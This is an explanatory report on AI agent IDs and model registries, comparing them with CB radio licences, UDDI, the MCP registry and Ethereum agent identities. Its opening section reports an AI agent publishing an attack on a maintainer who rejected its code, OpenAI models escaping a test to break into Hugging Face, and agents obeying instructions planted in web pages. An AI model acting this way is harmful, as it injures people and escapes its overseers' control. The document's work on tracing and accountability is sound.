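# What failed and dormant technology registries imply for AI agent IDs and model registries

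## What a register of AI agents or models is meant to do

A register, or registry, is an official or shared list that links an identifier (a number, name or cryptographic key) to facts about a thing and to someone responsible for it. Governments keep registers of companies, aircraft, medicines and chemicals, and some researchers, engineers and officials now want similar lists for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their proposals cover AI agents, and others cover the trained models that agents run on. An AI agent is software that is built on a model and takes actions, such as buying, filing or writing code, to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction.

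One reason to register agents is that an agent can harm someone who has no way of telling whose it is. In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub offered a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent behind the account published a blog post attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability to find out who is behind the machine". The operator later came forward anonymously, after leaving the agent running for six days. According to the operator's account on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, the agent had used models from several providers, so no single company had seen all of its work.

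A more serious case followed in July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers and taken many thousands of actions there. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own and had escaped from an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

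Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, attribute the difficulty to divided evidence. The victim sees the traffic but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to an account, but can't quickly tell which of its many concurrent sessions did the damage. Investigators can connect the two using platform records, payment trails and legal process. The paper accepts that this works for single incidents, but its concern is volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. A register of agents would therefore mainly speed up tracing that is already possible. It would have done little for Hugging Face unless the ID had stayed attached to the agent while it worked outside its test environment with stolen credentials.

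Tracing an agent's action can lead to more than one party. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the AI system into use. If a travel firm's agent overspends when booking a hotel for a traveller, the traveller is the principal and the firm is the deployer. The anonymous operator of the matplotlib agent was both principal and deployer.

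### What an agent ID contains

An agent ID is an identifier that an agent shows to others and that leads to information about the agent and the person or firm behind it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked out what such a thing would need. In their framework an ID holds an identifier plus "attributes", meaning any information that bears on the agent. (They use "deployer" more narrowly, for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.)

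The identifier attaches to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. An identifier for a whole system, such as ChatGPT, would be too coarse because two sessions with it can behave differently. Users give different instructions, an attacker may hijack one session and not another, and some sessions malfunction. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history. They suggest a two-part string, with one part for the system and one for the instance.

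Instances are harder to count than aircraft, because under these definitions a user creates a new one just by asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and consults other companies' agents. By the time federal investigators come to the owner's door three months later, some of the agents involved no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into distinct, lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the right one. A victim looking for someone to sue needs only thin identification, since it does not matter whether the copies count as one agent or seventeen if they can all be traced to the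 same owner.

Investigators reconstructing an accident may also want an ID for each instance of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such IDs so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop of 25 specialists, add that an ID scheme must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for those that exist for 20 years. People won't register such short-lived agents by hand, so software would have to issue most instance IDs automatically, under an entry for the principal or the deployer.

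Attributes can describe an instance's behaviour (past incidents), its properties (test results), its context (the instructions it received) or its relations (the instances that created it and those it has created). Chan and colleagues would begin with a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to parent and child instances. Investigators would rely heavily on the links. In one of their scenarios, a user has an agent create sub-agents that make scam calls. The telephone service logs each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and, perhaps with a warrant for the deployers' logs, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might reach the same user through internet addresses, though more slowly. They also concede that the scammer could choose a deployer that issues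 no IDs, and that anyone can break a chain of links by copying text by hand from one session into another.

The recipient of an ID must be able to trust it, and Chan and colleagues consider three ways to cheat. Someone could alter the ID in transit, which ordinary web encryption prevents. Someone could forge an ID from a reputable issuer, which a digital signature would expose. Or someone could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs would address this, much as C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from, binds a record of origin to a piece of content. These techniques don't ensure that the information in the ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues largely leave accuracy aside, though they note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

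On this account, people who run agents would get IDs for them under pressure from gatekeepers, parties that can refuse service to anything unregistered. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before a large transfer. Online services could slow down agents that show none. Cautious businesses could avoid dealing with such agents at all, which would encourage the use of IDs in the way that browser warnings pushed websites towards encrypted connections. The recommendation was for limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with some access still open to agents that have no ID. There was little new evidence by November 2025, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether ID frameworks would prove effective or practical at scale.

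### How a model registry differs

For models, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of the most capable ones. A developer would file an entry before releasing a model and confirm or correct it twice a year. The entry would name the developer and describe the model's size and architecture, the computation and data used to train it, its security arrangements and the results of any evaluations. After filing, the developer could release the model without waiting for approval, so registration would not amount to a licence. Enforcement would rely mainly on barring third parties from using unregistered models, with fines on the developer as a second resort.

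The two schemes differ in their unit of registration, meaning what gets one entry. A model registry has one entry per model, though a model may be running in a vast number of sessions at once. A government can learn from that entry who built the model and how it performed in tests. Few developers train models large enough to cross the usual threshold of training computation, so officials can list the likely registrants and notice who is missing. But a hacked company cannot use the entry to find out whose session attacked it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents relied on just three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so knowing the model family rules out hardly any suspects.

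An agent ID, by contrast, can identify an owner but contain no information about what the underlying model can do, unless somebody has added it.

### Five uses of a register

People want registers for different reasons, and information that serves one purpose can be useless or intrusive for another. Flanagan makes this point in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), which discusses recent debates at the IETF, where many of the internet's technical standards are written. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to grant it. A service can also check that an agent is authorized to act without learning who authorized it.

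In most discussions of accountability, the purpose of a register is to trace an AI agent or model after harm occurs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups this purpose with two related ones: letting counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions.

When a register is used to grant permission beforehand, the gatekeeper checks it for every request and not only when something has gone wrong, so it can serve its purpose even if no investigator ever consults it. Hadfield and colleagues suggest extra checks before agents open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

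Some registers are meant to help agents find each other. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a trial on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and sends the public one to the registry with a description of the agent. The registry checks that the registrant controls its web domain, then publishes a searchable entry. The prospect of business gives registrants a motive to join, but it gives scammers the same motive, and control of a domain name is weak proof of a registrant's identity.

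A government may also want statistics on how many powerful models exist, who makes them and how fast their abilities are growing. McKernon and colleagues put this visibility first among the benefits of a model registry. These statistics can still be useful with a few entries missing if officials know roughly where the gaps are, whereas a trace fails if the entry it needs is missing.

A register meant for public scrutiny has to be open, so that journalists, researchers and the people affected can see which systems are in use. This is one aim of the European Union's register of high-risk AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that registering a system there does not constrain what it does once it is running, and that most agents probably fall outside the listed high-risk uses. Outsiders can compile their own list, as Staufer and colleagues did, but they depend on what companies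 choose to publish. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 facts they looked for, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

Open records conflict with privacy. An agent that books a flight may hold details of its user's medical needs, budget and plans for a job interview, and a permanent identifier would let different services combine them. Hadfield and colleagues therefore favour a pseudonymous identifier that, like a licence plate, reveals little by itself, with a third-party registry holding the link to a legal person. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) likewise suggests that, by default, an agent could show that someone has authorised it without naming that person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in China in which CNNIC, the national domain-name registry, issues agent identifiers.

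### The chance of tracing a harmful event

For tracing, the number of entries is a poor measure of success. The better question is how often an investigator who starts from a harmful event ends at the responsible party. Four things have to go right:

P(traced) = P(R) × P(I | R) × P(C | R, I) × P(O | R, I, C)

R means that the agent (or drone, or radio) had an entry in the register, I means that someone could read the agent's own identifier at the event, C means that the record was correct, and O means that the investigator could obtain the record. Each probability applies only to harmful events and assumes that the conditions before it hold.

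In an invented example, 90% of agents are registered, but most people who intend harm don't register theirs, so registered agents cause only 20 of every 100 harmful events. Someone can read the agent's identifier in 90% of those 20 events, which leaves 18. The record is correct in 80% of the 18, which leaves about 14, and the investigator obtains it in 70% of those, which leaves about 10. The investigator therefore gets a correct record for about 10% of harmful events, even though the register is 90% complete. Perfect identifiers, perfect records and instant access would raise that figure only to 20%, because unregistered agents cause the other 80% of events.

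The result depends heavily on the 0.2, the share of harm caused by registered agents. For the unregistered tenth of agents to cause the other four fifths, each must cause harm at 36 times the rate of a registered one. That is believable for fraud but hardly for accidents. Chocron and colleagues distinguish malicious operators from well-meaning ones whose agents misread a goal or obey an instruction planted in a web page. Well-meaning operators probably register about as often as everyone else. If so, the figure for accidents is 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the chance of a trace rises to 45%. The same register could therefore be fairly useful against accidents but nearly useless against crime, which is a reason to assess the two separately.

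The other three conditions are not automatically met either. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they studied do not disclose by default that they are AI, let alone whose they are. Records go out of date when a deployer changes an agent's underlying model, so the Singapore Consensus calls for deployers to renew the agent's credentials when that happens. Access may depend on a warrant, on how long a company keeps its logs, or on a neutral custodian of the kind Hadfield and colleagues suggest, who would release names only after due process. Safeguards like these deliberately make records harder to obtain, to protect privacy.

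The formula leaves out the danger that a criminal's agent could carry somebody else's ID, giving the investigator a clear but wrong answer. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users could face accusations they cannot rebut, and advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

### Ways to fail, and the choice of cases

A register can fail before it exists, when a legislature calls for one and nobody builds it. A court may strike a register down because the agency had no power to create it. People may not register because they face no consequences for staying out. The data may be wrong, through carelessness or fraud, or the register may be full and accurate but never consulted. A government may also repeal a register, which is not always a failure, since general rules sometimes serve the same purpose without one. A dormant register exists in law or on a server but has few entries,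 is rarely consulted or is not enforced. Several of these problems often occur together, because errors discourage people from consulting a register, and errors go uncorrected when nobody consults it.

Radios, web services, drones, robots, software components, phone companies and government algorithms are useful comparisons because each raised a problem that AI agents also raise. Citizens band radios were cheap and numerous, and it was hard to identify who was speaking on them. Web services were programs that had to find other programs. A drone can do damage far from its operator. The European robot register was meant to prepare for autonomous machines before they were common. Software components are nested inside one another, as models are inside agents. Phone callers can fake the number they display. Government algorithms affect people who never chose to deal with them.

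Most of these registers disappointed. They are instructive, but studying them alone can mislead, because a feature that failed registers share does not explain their failure if successful registers have it too. For example, if every failed register had relied on information from the registrants themselves, we would still need to check how registers of aircraft or companies get their information before blaming self-reporting. The comparison therefore has to include registers that people do use. Even then, the cases are few, are not a random sample, and differ in law, technology and period all at once. They can make some explanations of failure more credible than others, but we cannot use them to estimate the probability that a register of AI agents will fail.

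## Citizens band radio: a licence that millions ignored

Citizens band (CB) radio is a short-range voice service on shared channels. Americans used it in cars, trucks, homes and small businesses long before mobile phones were common. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, set up a citizens radio service in 1945, but cheap equipment was lacking and it had issued only about 40,000 licences by 1958. That year it opened frequencies that less expensive sets could use, and this part of the service became CB. Operators had to hold a licence, renew it every five years and give a call sign at the start and end of each transmission. Applicants did not have to show that they needed a radio. These details come from *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

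Each licence registered an operator's whole station, which could include several radios, rather than individual devices. By GAO's figures, the 1.5 million licences of June 1975 covered almost six million transmitters, or about four each. AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977) estimated that 20 million sets were in use by 1977. Thomas Houser, the White House's director of telecommunications policy, counted just over five million licences in October 1976, in a letter filed with Keller's *White House Meeting on CB Radio* (1976). At four radios per licence, five million licences would have covered all 20 million sets, so these figures don't show that some 15 million radios were illegal.

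### Growth and backlog

Sales of CB sets more than doubled in 1974, then doubled again in 1975 and in 1976, according to the AP guide. Truckers were using the radios to warn each other about police radar and open weighing stations, and the wider public soon joined in. The FCC was not prepared for the licence applications that followed. In 1975 an examiner could spend only about two minutes on each one. FCC commissioner James Quello (1976, in *CB Radio*) wrote that about 600,000 were arriving each month by 1976. The figure had reached a million a month by the time of the FCC's *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* (1977). Processing that many at two minutes each would take more than 200 full-time examiners.

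Buyers waited months for their licences, and Quello acknowledged that the delays often led people to transmit illegally. In 1976 the FCC introduced a temporary permit that let new owners transmit as soon as they had posted their applications. The agency also held 5,000 to 6,000 licences that the post office could not deliver, often because the address was wrong or the applicant had moved.

GAO found no reliable count of the operators who never applied for a licence. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, and other estimates ran from 50% to 80% of all violators. When FCC staff inspected trucks fitted with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. Rule-breakers and truckers are not a representative sample of CB users, so none of these percentages can be reliably applied to the whole service. As a rough illustration of scale, if a third of all operators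 had lacked a licence when five million people held one, there would have been 2.5 million unlicensed operators.

### Why operators could skip the licence

Shops sold CB sets to people who had not yet applied for a licence, and the sets worked without one. Operators could call themselves whatever they liked; GAO's examples include Silver Fox, Bootlegger and Mule Skinner. Friends could recognise a nickname as easily as a call sign, so even users who wanted to be recognised had little need for a call sign. Failure to give one was the most common violation in fiscal year 1974, accounting for about a quarter of the 9,600 that the FCC cited.

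To find an operator who gave no call sign, FCC engineers had to drive around with direction-finding equipment. In the operations GAO observed, locating one violator took up to an hour. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams for the whole country but had money for only four.

The FCC could fine only licence holders, and the fines were small. The maximum was $100 per violation, which the FCC usually reduced to $25 until 1975. Unlicensed operators normally got a warning letter. The FCC could refer them for criminal prosecution, but it thought this too severe for most cases. Registering therefore made people easier to punish for breaking the same rules. GAO wanted Congress to correct this, and in 1976 Quello was still asking for the power to fine unlicensed operators. A law on AI agents that allowed regulators to penalise only registered deployers would create the same incentive not to register.

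Prosecutors were reluctant to enforce the CB rules. A 1974 memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios*, described them as "virtually unenforceable". Violations were hard to detect, and prosecutors and courts tended to regard them as harmless.

More licences would not have solved the tracing problem, because operators seldom gave their call signs and investigators had nothing to look up. GAO noted that the FCC often detected violations but could not cite anyone for them. If the FCC's estimate was right, about two thirds of serious violators already had an entry in its records, and most of the addresses were probably good. When GAO sent questionnaires to 588 business users whose licences were about to expire, 91 came back as undeliverable, or about 15%, which is tolerable for records nearly five years old.

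In 1973 the Pennsylvania state police asked the FCC to identify truckers who were using CB to get around speed and weight limits. The FCC refused such requests because federal law prohibited it from disclosing the conversations it monitored.

In February 1975 the FCC began to consider requiring each new transmitter to send an identification code automatically. This would have dealt with the missing call signs, but the agency told GAO that several problems would remain. Someone would have to register each transmitter to its owner and register it again after every resale. Existing sets would not change, so most radios would lack the feature for six to eight years. Some owners would alter their sets to defeat it.

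### Whether the fee mattered

A five-year licence cost $20 until early 1975. The FCC's fee schedule, reprinted in AMECO's *CB Rules & Regulations* (1976), lists a $4 fee from 1 March 1975, and the agency stopped charging in 1977. GAO expected the cut to bring some unlicensed operators into the system. Licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, but sales of sets were doubling every year, so licences would have increased even at $20. The million applications a month in 1977 are just as hard to attribute to the fee, because the FCC had recently expanded CB from 23 channels to 40. Nobody had measured the share of operators with a licence before and after each change, which would be needed to isolate the fee's effect.

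A lower fee could have only a limited effect, probably because the FCC collected so little in fines. In fiscal years 1972 to 1974 it collected about $106,000 in CB fines, or $35,000 a year. With somewhat less than a million licences, that was roughly four cents per licence per year. A licence cost $4 a year at the old price and 80 cents at the new one. Even at 80 cents, a person who cared only about money would have done better to stay unlicensed, since the usual penalty was a letter.

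Many people paid anyway, out of respect for the law or because they overestimated the risk. The fee and the months of waiting probably put off some of the others. But even a free licence gave its holder nothing that the radio did not already provide, and it exposed the holder to fines.

### Could shops have enforced it?

Arguably, the FCC ran a workable system badly. In June 1976 White House staff interested in deregulation met CB manufacturers and user groups to discuss whether to end the licence. The staff had expected the industry to welcome the idea, but the visitors unanimously wanted to keep licensing, according to a memo by White House aide Lynn May in the same file as Keller's. They said that the temporary permit had removed the main source of frustration, and that a licence reminded users that they were responsible for what they did with their sets. They also suggested it might be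 better to issue permanent licences at the point of sale, as with firearms. May advised dropping the proposal to abolish the licence, though he recorded that the Council of Economic Advisers saw no law-enforcement value in licensing.

Quello made a similar complaint in 1984, when the FCC was changing its requirements for licensed radio technicians. He argued that an adequate licensing programme could bring significant benefits but that the agency had not had one for years (Quello (1984), in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*). He blamed an unwillingness to spend enough on it. Technicians had to pass tests and CB users did not, so his point applies only partly to CB.

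With licensing at the point of sale, few buyers of new sets could have avoided the register, because shops would have enforced it. But the register would still have missed private resales and the millions of radios that people already owned. Operators could also still have used nicknames on the air. To trace them, the FCC would have needed the automatic identifier too, with a record of each transmitter and its current owner. That system might have worked after a decade or so, but it would have been much larger than the one the FCC was already failing to staff, and courts did not take the offences seriously.

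### Licence by rule

In 1982, Congress allowed the FCC to authorise some radio services "by rule", which gives permission to everyone who follows the published rules, with no individual application or entry in a register. According to the FCC's *Part 95 Personal Radio Service Reform* (2017), Congress had concluded that the benefits of licensing large numbers of low-power stations individually did not justify the administrative cost. The FCC ended individual CB licences in 1983, so unlicensed operators who otherwise obeyed the rules became legal without doing anything.

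The agency kept its rules on channels, transmitting power and antennas, as well as its technical requirements for equipment, which apply before a radio reaches the user. According to the AP guide, more than 70 firms made or imported CB sets, and a regulator can supervise 70 firms much more easily than several million operators. The control was imperfect. In 1975 GAO found amplifiers on sale for less than $85 that could raise a CB set's power to about ten times the legal limit, and the FCC had just prohibited them.

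When the FCC gave up the licence, it lost its list of users. The list had been a poor tool for catching offenders, but it had other uses. GAO drew its survey sample from it and learned that 31% of the business users who answered did not intend to renew, mostly because of congestion and idle chatter. GAO also thought the FCC should send new licensees a free, simplified copy of the rules, which was easy to do with their addresses on file. The licence figures had also given the government a rough idea of how fast CB was growing. A government that regulated AI through the few companies that supply the models, and kept no register of deployers, would give up the same kind of information.

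### Family and general mobile radios

The FCC faced many of the same problems again with two newer services. The General Mobile Radio Service requires an individual licence and allows powerful radios and repeaters, which are fixed stations that retransmit signals over a wide area. The Family Radio Service is for low-power walkie-talkies and requires no licence. Manufacturers combined the two in one cheap handset, which users needed a licence to operate on some channels and power settings but not on others. Shops sold these radios in pairs as walkie-talkies, generally without any prominent notice that buyers might need a licence.

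Most buyers did not get a licence. Garmin alone claimed to have sold more than 500,000 general mobile radios, while the FCC's database held about 40,000 active licences for the whole service. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a licence covers a family and some buyers may have used only the licence-free channels. Still, 500,000 radios make 250,000 pairs, so even if every licence had belonged to a Garmin customer, about five pairs in six would have had no licence. Like drone owners who do not register, many of these buyers may not have known about the requirement.

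The FCC's *Review of Personal Radio Services Rules* (2010) proposed replacing individual general mobile licences with licence by rule. Most commenters objected, fearing that users would stop following the etiquette that makes shared channels bearable, such as listening before talking. Many gave their call signs, so the FCC was hearing largely from people who had bothered to get a licence.

In its *Personal Radio Service Reform* (2017), the FCC eventually reclassified most of the combination handsets as family radios, which required no licence, and raised that service's power limit to two watts on many channels so that they would fit. It also arranged to stop the sale of new combination models. The agency expected these changes to bring hundreds of thousands of people into compliance, chiefly by legalising what they were already doing. The more powerful general mobile stations still needed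 an individual licence, but the FCC lengthened its term from five years to ten.

The FCC kept that licence because of repeaters. A faulty, unattended repeater can block one of the service's eight pairs of channels over a wide area, and other users need to reach its owner quickly. According to the FCC, the most practical way is to note the call sign that the station transmits and look it up in the licence database. The register is much more likely to work here than it was for CB, because repeaters are expensive, stay in one place and serve a whole community of users, and the owner of a broken one usually has no reason to hide and wants to hear about the fault.

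## Public directories of web services, and the agent directories that resemble them

Companies that sell services online want strangers to find them, so a directory of those services should fill up without the licences and fines that failed with CB radio. In September 2000, IBM, Microsoft and Ariba, a maker of purchasing software, announced UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), a standard for listing web services. These are programs that other firms' programs can call over the internet, for instance to check a customer's credit. The sponsors ran a free public directory based on the standard, the UDDI Business Registry, until January 2006. Several directories of AI agents now work in much the same way.

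### Publishing, searching and connecting

Anyone could publish an entry in UDDI. An entry held "white pages" with the firm's contact details, "yellow pages" that classified the firm by industry, and "green pages" with technical information about its services (Papazoglou, *Web Services*, 2008). According to Microsoft's documentation, UDDI stored links to the technical descriptions, not the descriptions themselves.

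A programmer looking for a credit-check service could search the directory through a web page or from another program. The result led to a file on the provider's server, written in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL), that described the messages the service accepted. The programmer's software used that file to call the service without going through the directory, so the directory entry could stay the same even after the provider moved the service or switched it off.

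*A Survey of Public Web Services* (Kim and Rosu, 2004) checked the directory every week from August 2003 to January 2004. The directory listed about 1,200 services, but about 67% of the listings led to no retrievable WSDL file. About 16% of the services that did have a file were down, so roughly 28% of all listed services worked. Over the six months, the number of listings rose slightly while the number with a file fell.

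*Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* (Al-Masri and Mahmoud, 2008) repeated the exercise in October 2007 with public UDDI registries that were still reachable after the closure. Of 1,405 listings, 53% had dead links and only 17% led to a valid service description. The study's software also found 3,672 services through search engines, and 80% of those were valid. The comparison favors search engines because they drop dead pages automatically. The validity test also discarded duplicates, so some "invalid" listings may have been second copies of working services. Even so, 174 of the registry listings had malformed web addresses, which a simple check at registration would have caught.

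### Why the public directory closed

IBM, Microsoft and SAP, which ran the directory by the end, said it had been a test and had served its purpose. In a notice circulated as *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, a document of the standards body OASIS, they said the main goal was to prove that different companies' UDDI software could work together. They said this goal was "met and far exceeded", with more than 50,000 entries copied between the sponsors' sites. That total presumably included companies and technical protocols as well as services, since the surveys found far fewer services. OASIS had approved the specifications, and software vendors had built them into products.

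This account is partly convincing. Engineers can test whether directories copy entries correctly even if the entries are false, and Al-Masri and Mahmoud thought that people had published many entries only for testing. But supporters had hoped for more when the directory opened. In eWeek's *Web Services Registry Open for Business*, a co-author of the specification presented the directory as a solution to the problem of finding services.

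*Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a Microsoft employee's post on the company's blog, gave a less flattering explanation. It described what happened as a tragedy of the commons, in which nobody looks after a shared resource. The directory had no direct funding, so no one checked quality or removed dead entries. Registrants had little reason to do it themselves, since a stale entry did them no harm.

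Better upkeep might not have brought in users, though. Jason Bloomberg, an analyst quoted in Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*, said that companies don't form business relationships automatically, because there is "always a human element". *Active Web Service Registries* (Treiber and Dustdar, 2007) describes a case that supports him. Wisur, an Austrian seller of business reports, had registered in a public UDDI directory, but its sales process hardly needed one. A salesperson approached a customer and negotiated a contract, then the two firms' developers exchanged technical details by email or telephone. The customer got the user IDs it needed to call the live service only after testing, so a program that found Wisur in even a perfect directory could not have bought anything.

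Search engines are a weaker explanation for the closure. In October 2006, nine months after the directory closed, Al-Masri and Mahmoud's crawl still found more services through registries (1,248) than through search engines (951). Search engines pulled far ahead only during the following year. They probably did not cause the closure, though they may have removed any reason to revive the public directory.

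The most basic problem seems to be that few customers wanted to find suppliers through a public directory. Vetting would have made the directory accurate, but it would still have had few users and so little money for more vetting. The evidence is incomplete because both surveys counted entries, not searches. UDDI did survive inside companies, and Microsoft and IBM sold it as part of their server software.

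As a remedy, Treiber and Dustdar proposed that each provider publish its list of services on its own website, as a news feed that other sites could combine with other providers' feeds. Agent cards follow a similar plan.

### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets AI agents from different organisations give each other tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and more than 150 organisations support it. Microsoft and SAP, two of the companies that had closed the UDDI directory, helped found the Linux Foundation project.

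An agent card is a small file that an agent's operator puts at a fixed location on its website. The card lists the agent's name, skills and address, the organisation behind it and the login it requires. Another agent can fetch the card from any domain it knows, and directories can collect cards into searchable lists. Anyone with a website can publish a card. The operator may sign it cryptographically, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that the signature does not show that the card's claims are true. The same applies to a signature on an agent ID.

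The card sits on the operator's own site, so it disappears when the site does. This fixes one of UDDI's faults, which was that an entry could remain after its owner's server was gone, but an operator can still leave an inaccurate card on a working site. People also still need a way to find domains they haven't been told about, so someone has to compile a list.

Few companies seem to have published agent cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for them on 22,341 hosts in a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 served a card, or about 0.3%. By Lane's grading, only ten cards met every structural requirement of the current standard. Fifteen were at a location that the standard had abandoned a year earlier, where up-to-date software would not look. The catalogue covers ordinary software companies,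 many of which may have no agent to advertise, so these figures don't measure what share of agents have a card.

### The registry of MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, such as a search of a company's files. The MCP registry lists these servers, so it mostly covers tools that agents use rather than the agents themselves. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry in September 2025 as a public catalogue of self-reported information that other directories could copy, filter and add to.

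To list a server in the Model Context Protocol registry, publishers must prove that they control the name they use, either by logging into GitHub or by showing that they own a web domain. This improves on UDDI because a stranger can't easily publish under somebody else's GitHub name. But the proof doesn't show whether the server works, and, according to the protocol's documentation, the registry leaves security checks of the code to others.

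Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested that in August 2026, when the registry listed 24,135 servers. Afsar drew 400 at random from those that users install on their own computers through npm, a large collection of JavaScript software. Each got one attempt, with no repairs and no passwords. The results were:

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Started and answered correctly | 195 | 48.8% |
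| Did not complete the opening exchange | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Had no package to download | 2 | 0.5% |

If every server that needed credentials had worked once given them, the working share would be 62%. Some of the others might have started on a second attempt. Either way, the result is better than the roughly 28% for UDDI in 2003, but the MCP registry was less than a year old and most of its entries were even newer. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, counted only 3,510 servers at the end of April, so more than four in five of the August entries had probably been there for under four months. Many of the servers that failed may therefore have been broken from the start, in which case an automatic test at registration would have caught them.

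Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* lists non-functioning servers, malware and spam among the things the registry's maintainers remove. The maintainers also warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". More than a third of Afsar's sample failed to start, so they evidently do not apply the rule on non-functioning servers systematically.

Remote servers, which run on somebody else's computers, are now the larger group, and the evidence on them is thinner. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, could connect to 20 of 29 in the official registry and 56 of 150 in Smithery, a commercial directory. Sohail dates the measurement to June 2025, which seems inconsistent with the official registry's launch that September. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports repeated internet scans for MCP servers, in which 193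 of 464 had become unreachable about three days later. A directory that included temporary servers like these would have to check them every few days.

A working entry can still mislead. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 21,643 servers and found 2,548 whose entries pointed to code repositories that were no longer available. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same registered name, and the protocol does not alert people who have already installed them. Many owners may have just changed hosting companies, but an attacker who took over a trusted name could make the same change. The age of an entry also gives little warning. Bharti found that three quarters of the entries with enough history to compare had never changed, which could mean they were stable or abandoned.

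AI agents might supply the demand that UDDI lacked, since they can read a description and pick a tool without a programmer or a salesperson. But 63 of the 76 remote servers that Sohail reached required a login. An agent may manage this alone if it only has to open an account, but a contract like Wisur's would still need people. The commercial directories that copy the MCP registry also have their own customers, which gives them a reason to pay for the checking that nobody funded at UDDI.

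### Identities on Ethereum

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls), and on compatible networks. Anyone who pays the network's fee can create an identity, a digital token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. Separate registries hold reviews from clients and, in principle, independent checks of the agent's work.

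No sponsor can close this directory as IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed theirs, but dead entries are permanent too. An owner can point the token to a new file, but nobody can delete pointers from the ledger, which a draft of the standard published by Ethereum presents as a feature. The draft also states that the standard cannot guarantee that advertised abilities work or are harmless.

Most registered identities do not lead to a usable agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. The overall figure, about 7%, is an upper limit on the share with both a valid file and a working service, because owners may have switched off services they declared. More than half of the Ethereum identities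 pointed to no file at all. People also registered in bulk on Ethereum, where fewer than 3% of the registration transactions created nearly half of the identities.

The reviews were meant to help agents choose whom to trust, but they are cheap to fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as belonging to groups of accounts acting together. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no reviews left. They estimate that manipulating a reputation typically costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) later counted 386,665 identities across 26 networks and likewise warns that the size of the registry does not indicate use. BNB Smart Chain had most of the identities, and about one review for every twenty identities.

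### NANDA and company registries

The NANDA index, a design that began at the MIT Media Lab, would hold only a short signed record for each agent, with a pointer to a fuller description elsewhere. Other registries could connect their agents to it, and outside parties could certify some of the claims in a description. Copies of a record would expire after a set time, so that changes and withdrawals spread quickly. This addresses stale copies, but someone would still have to notice when an owner abandons an agent without withdrawing its record.

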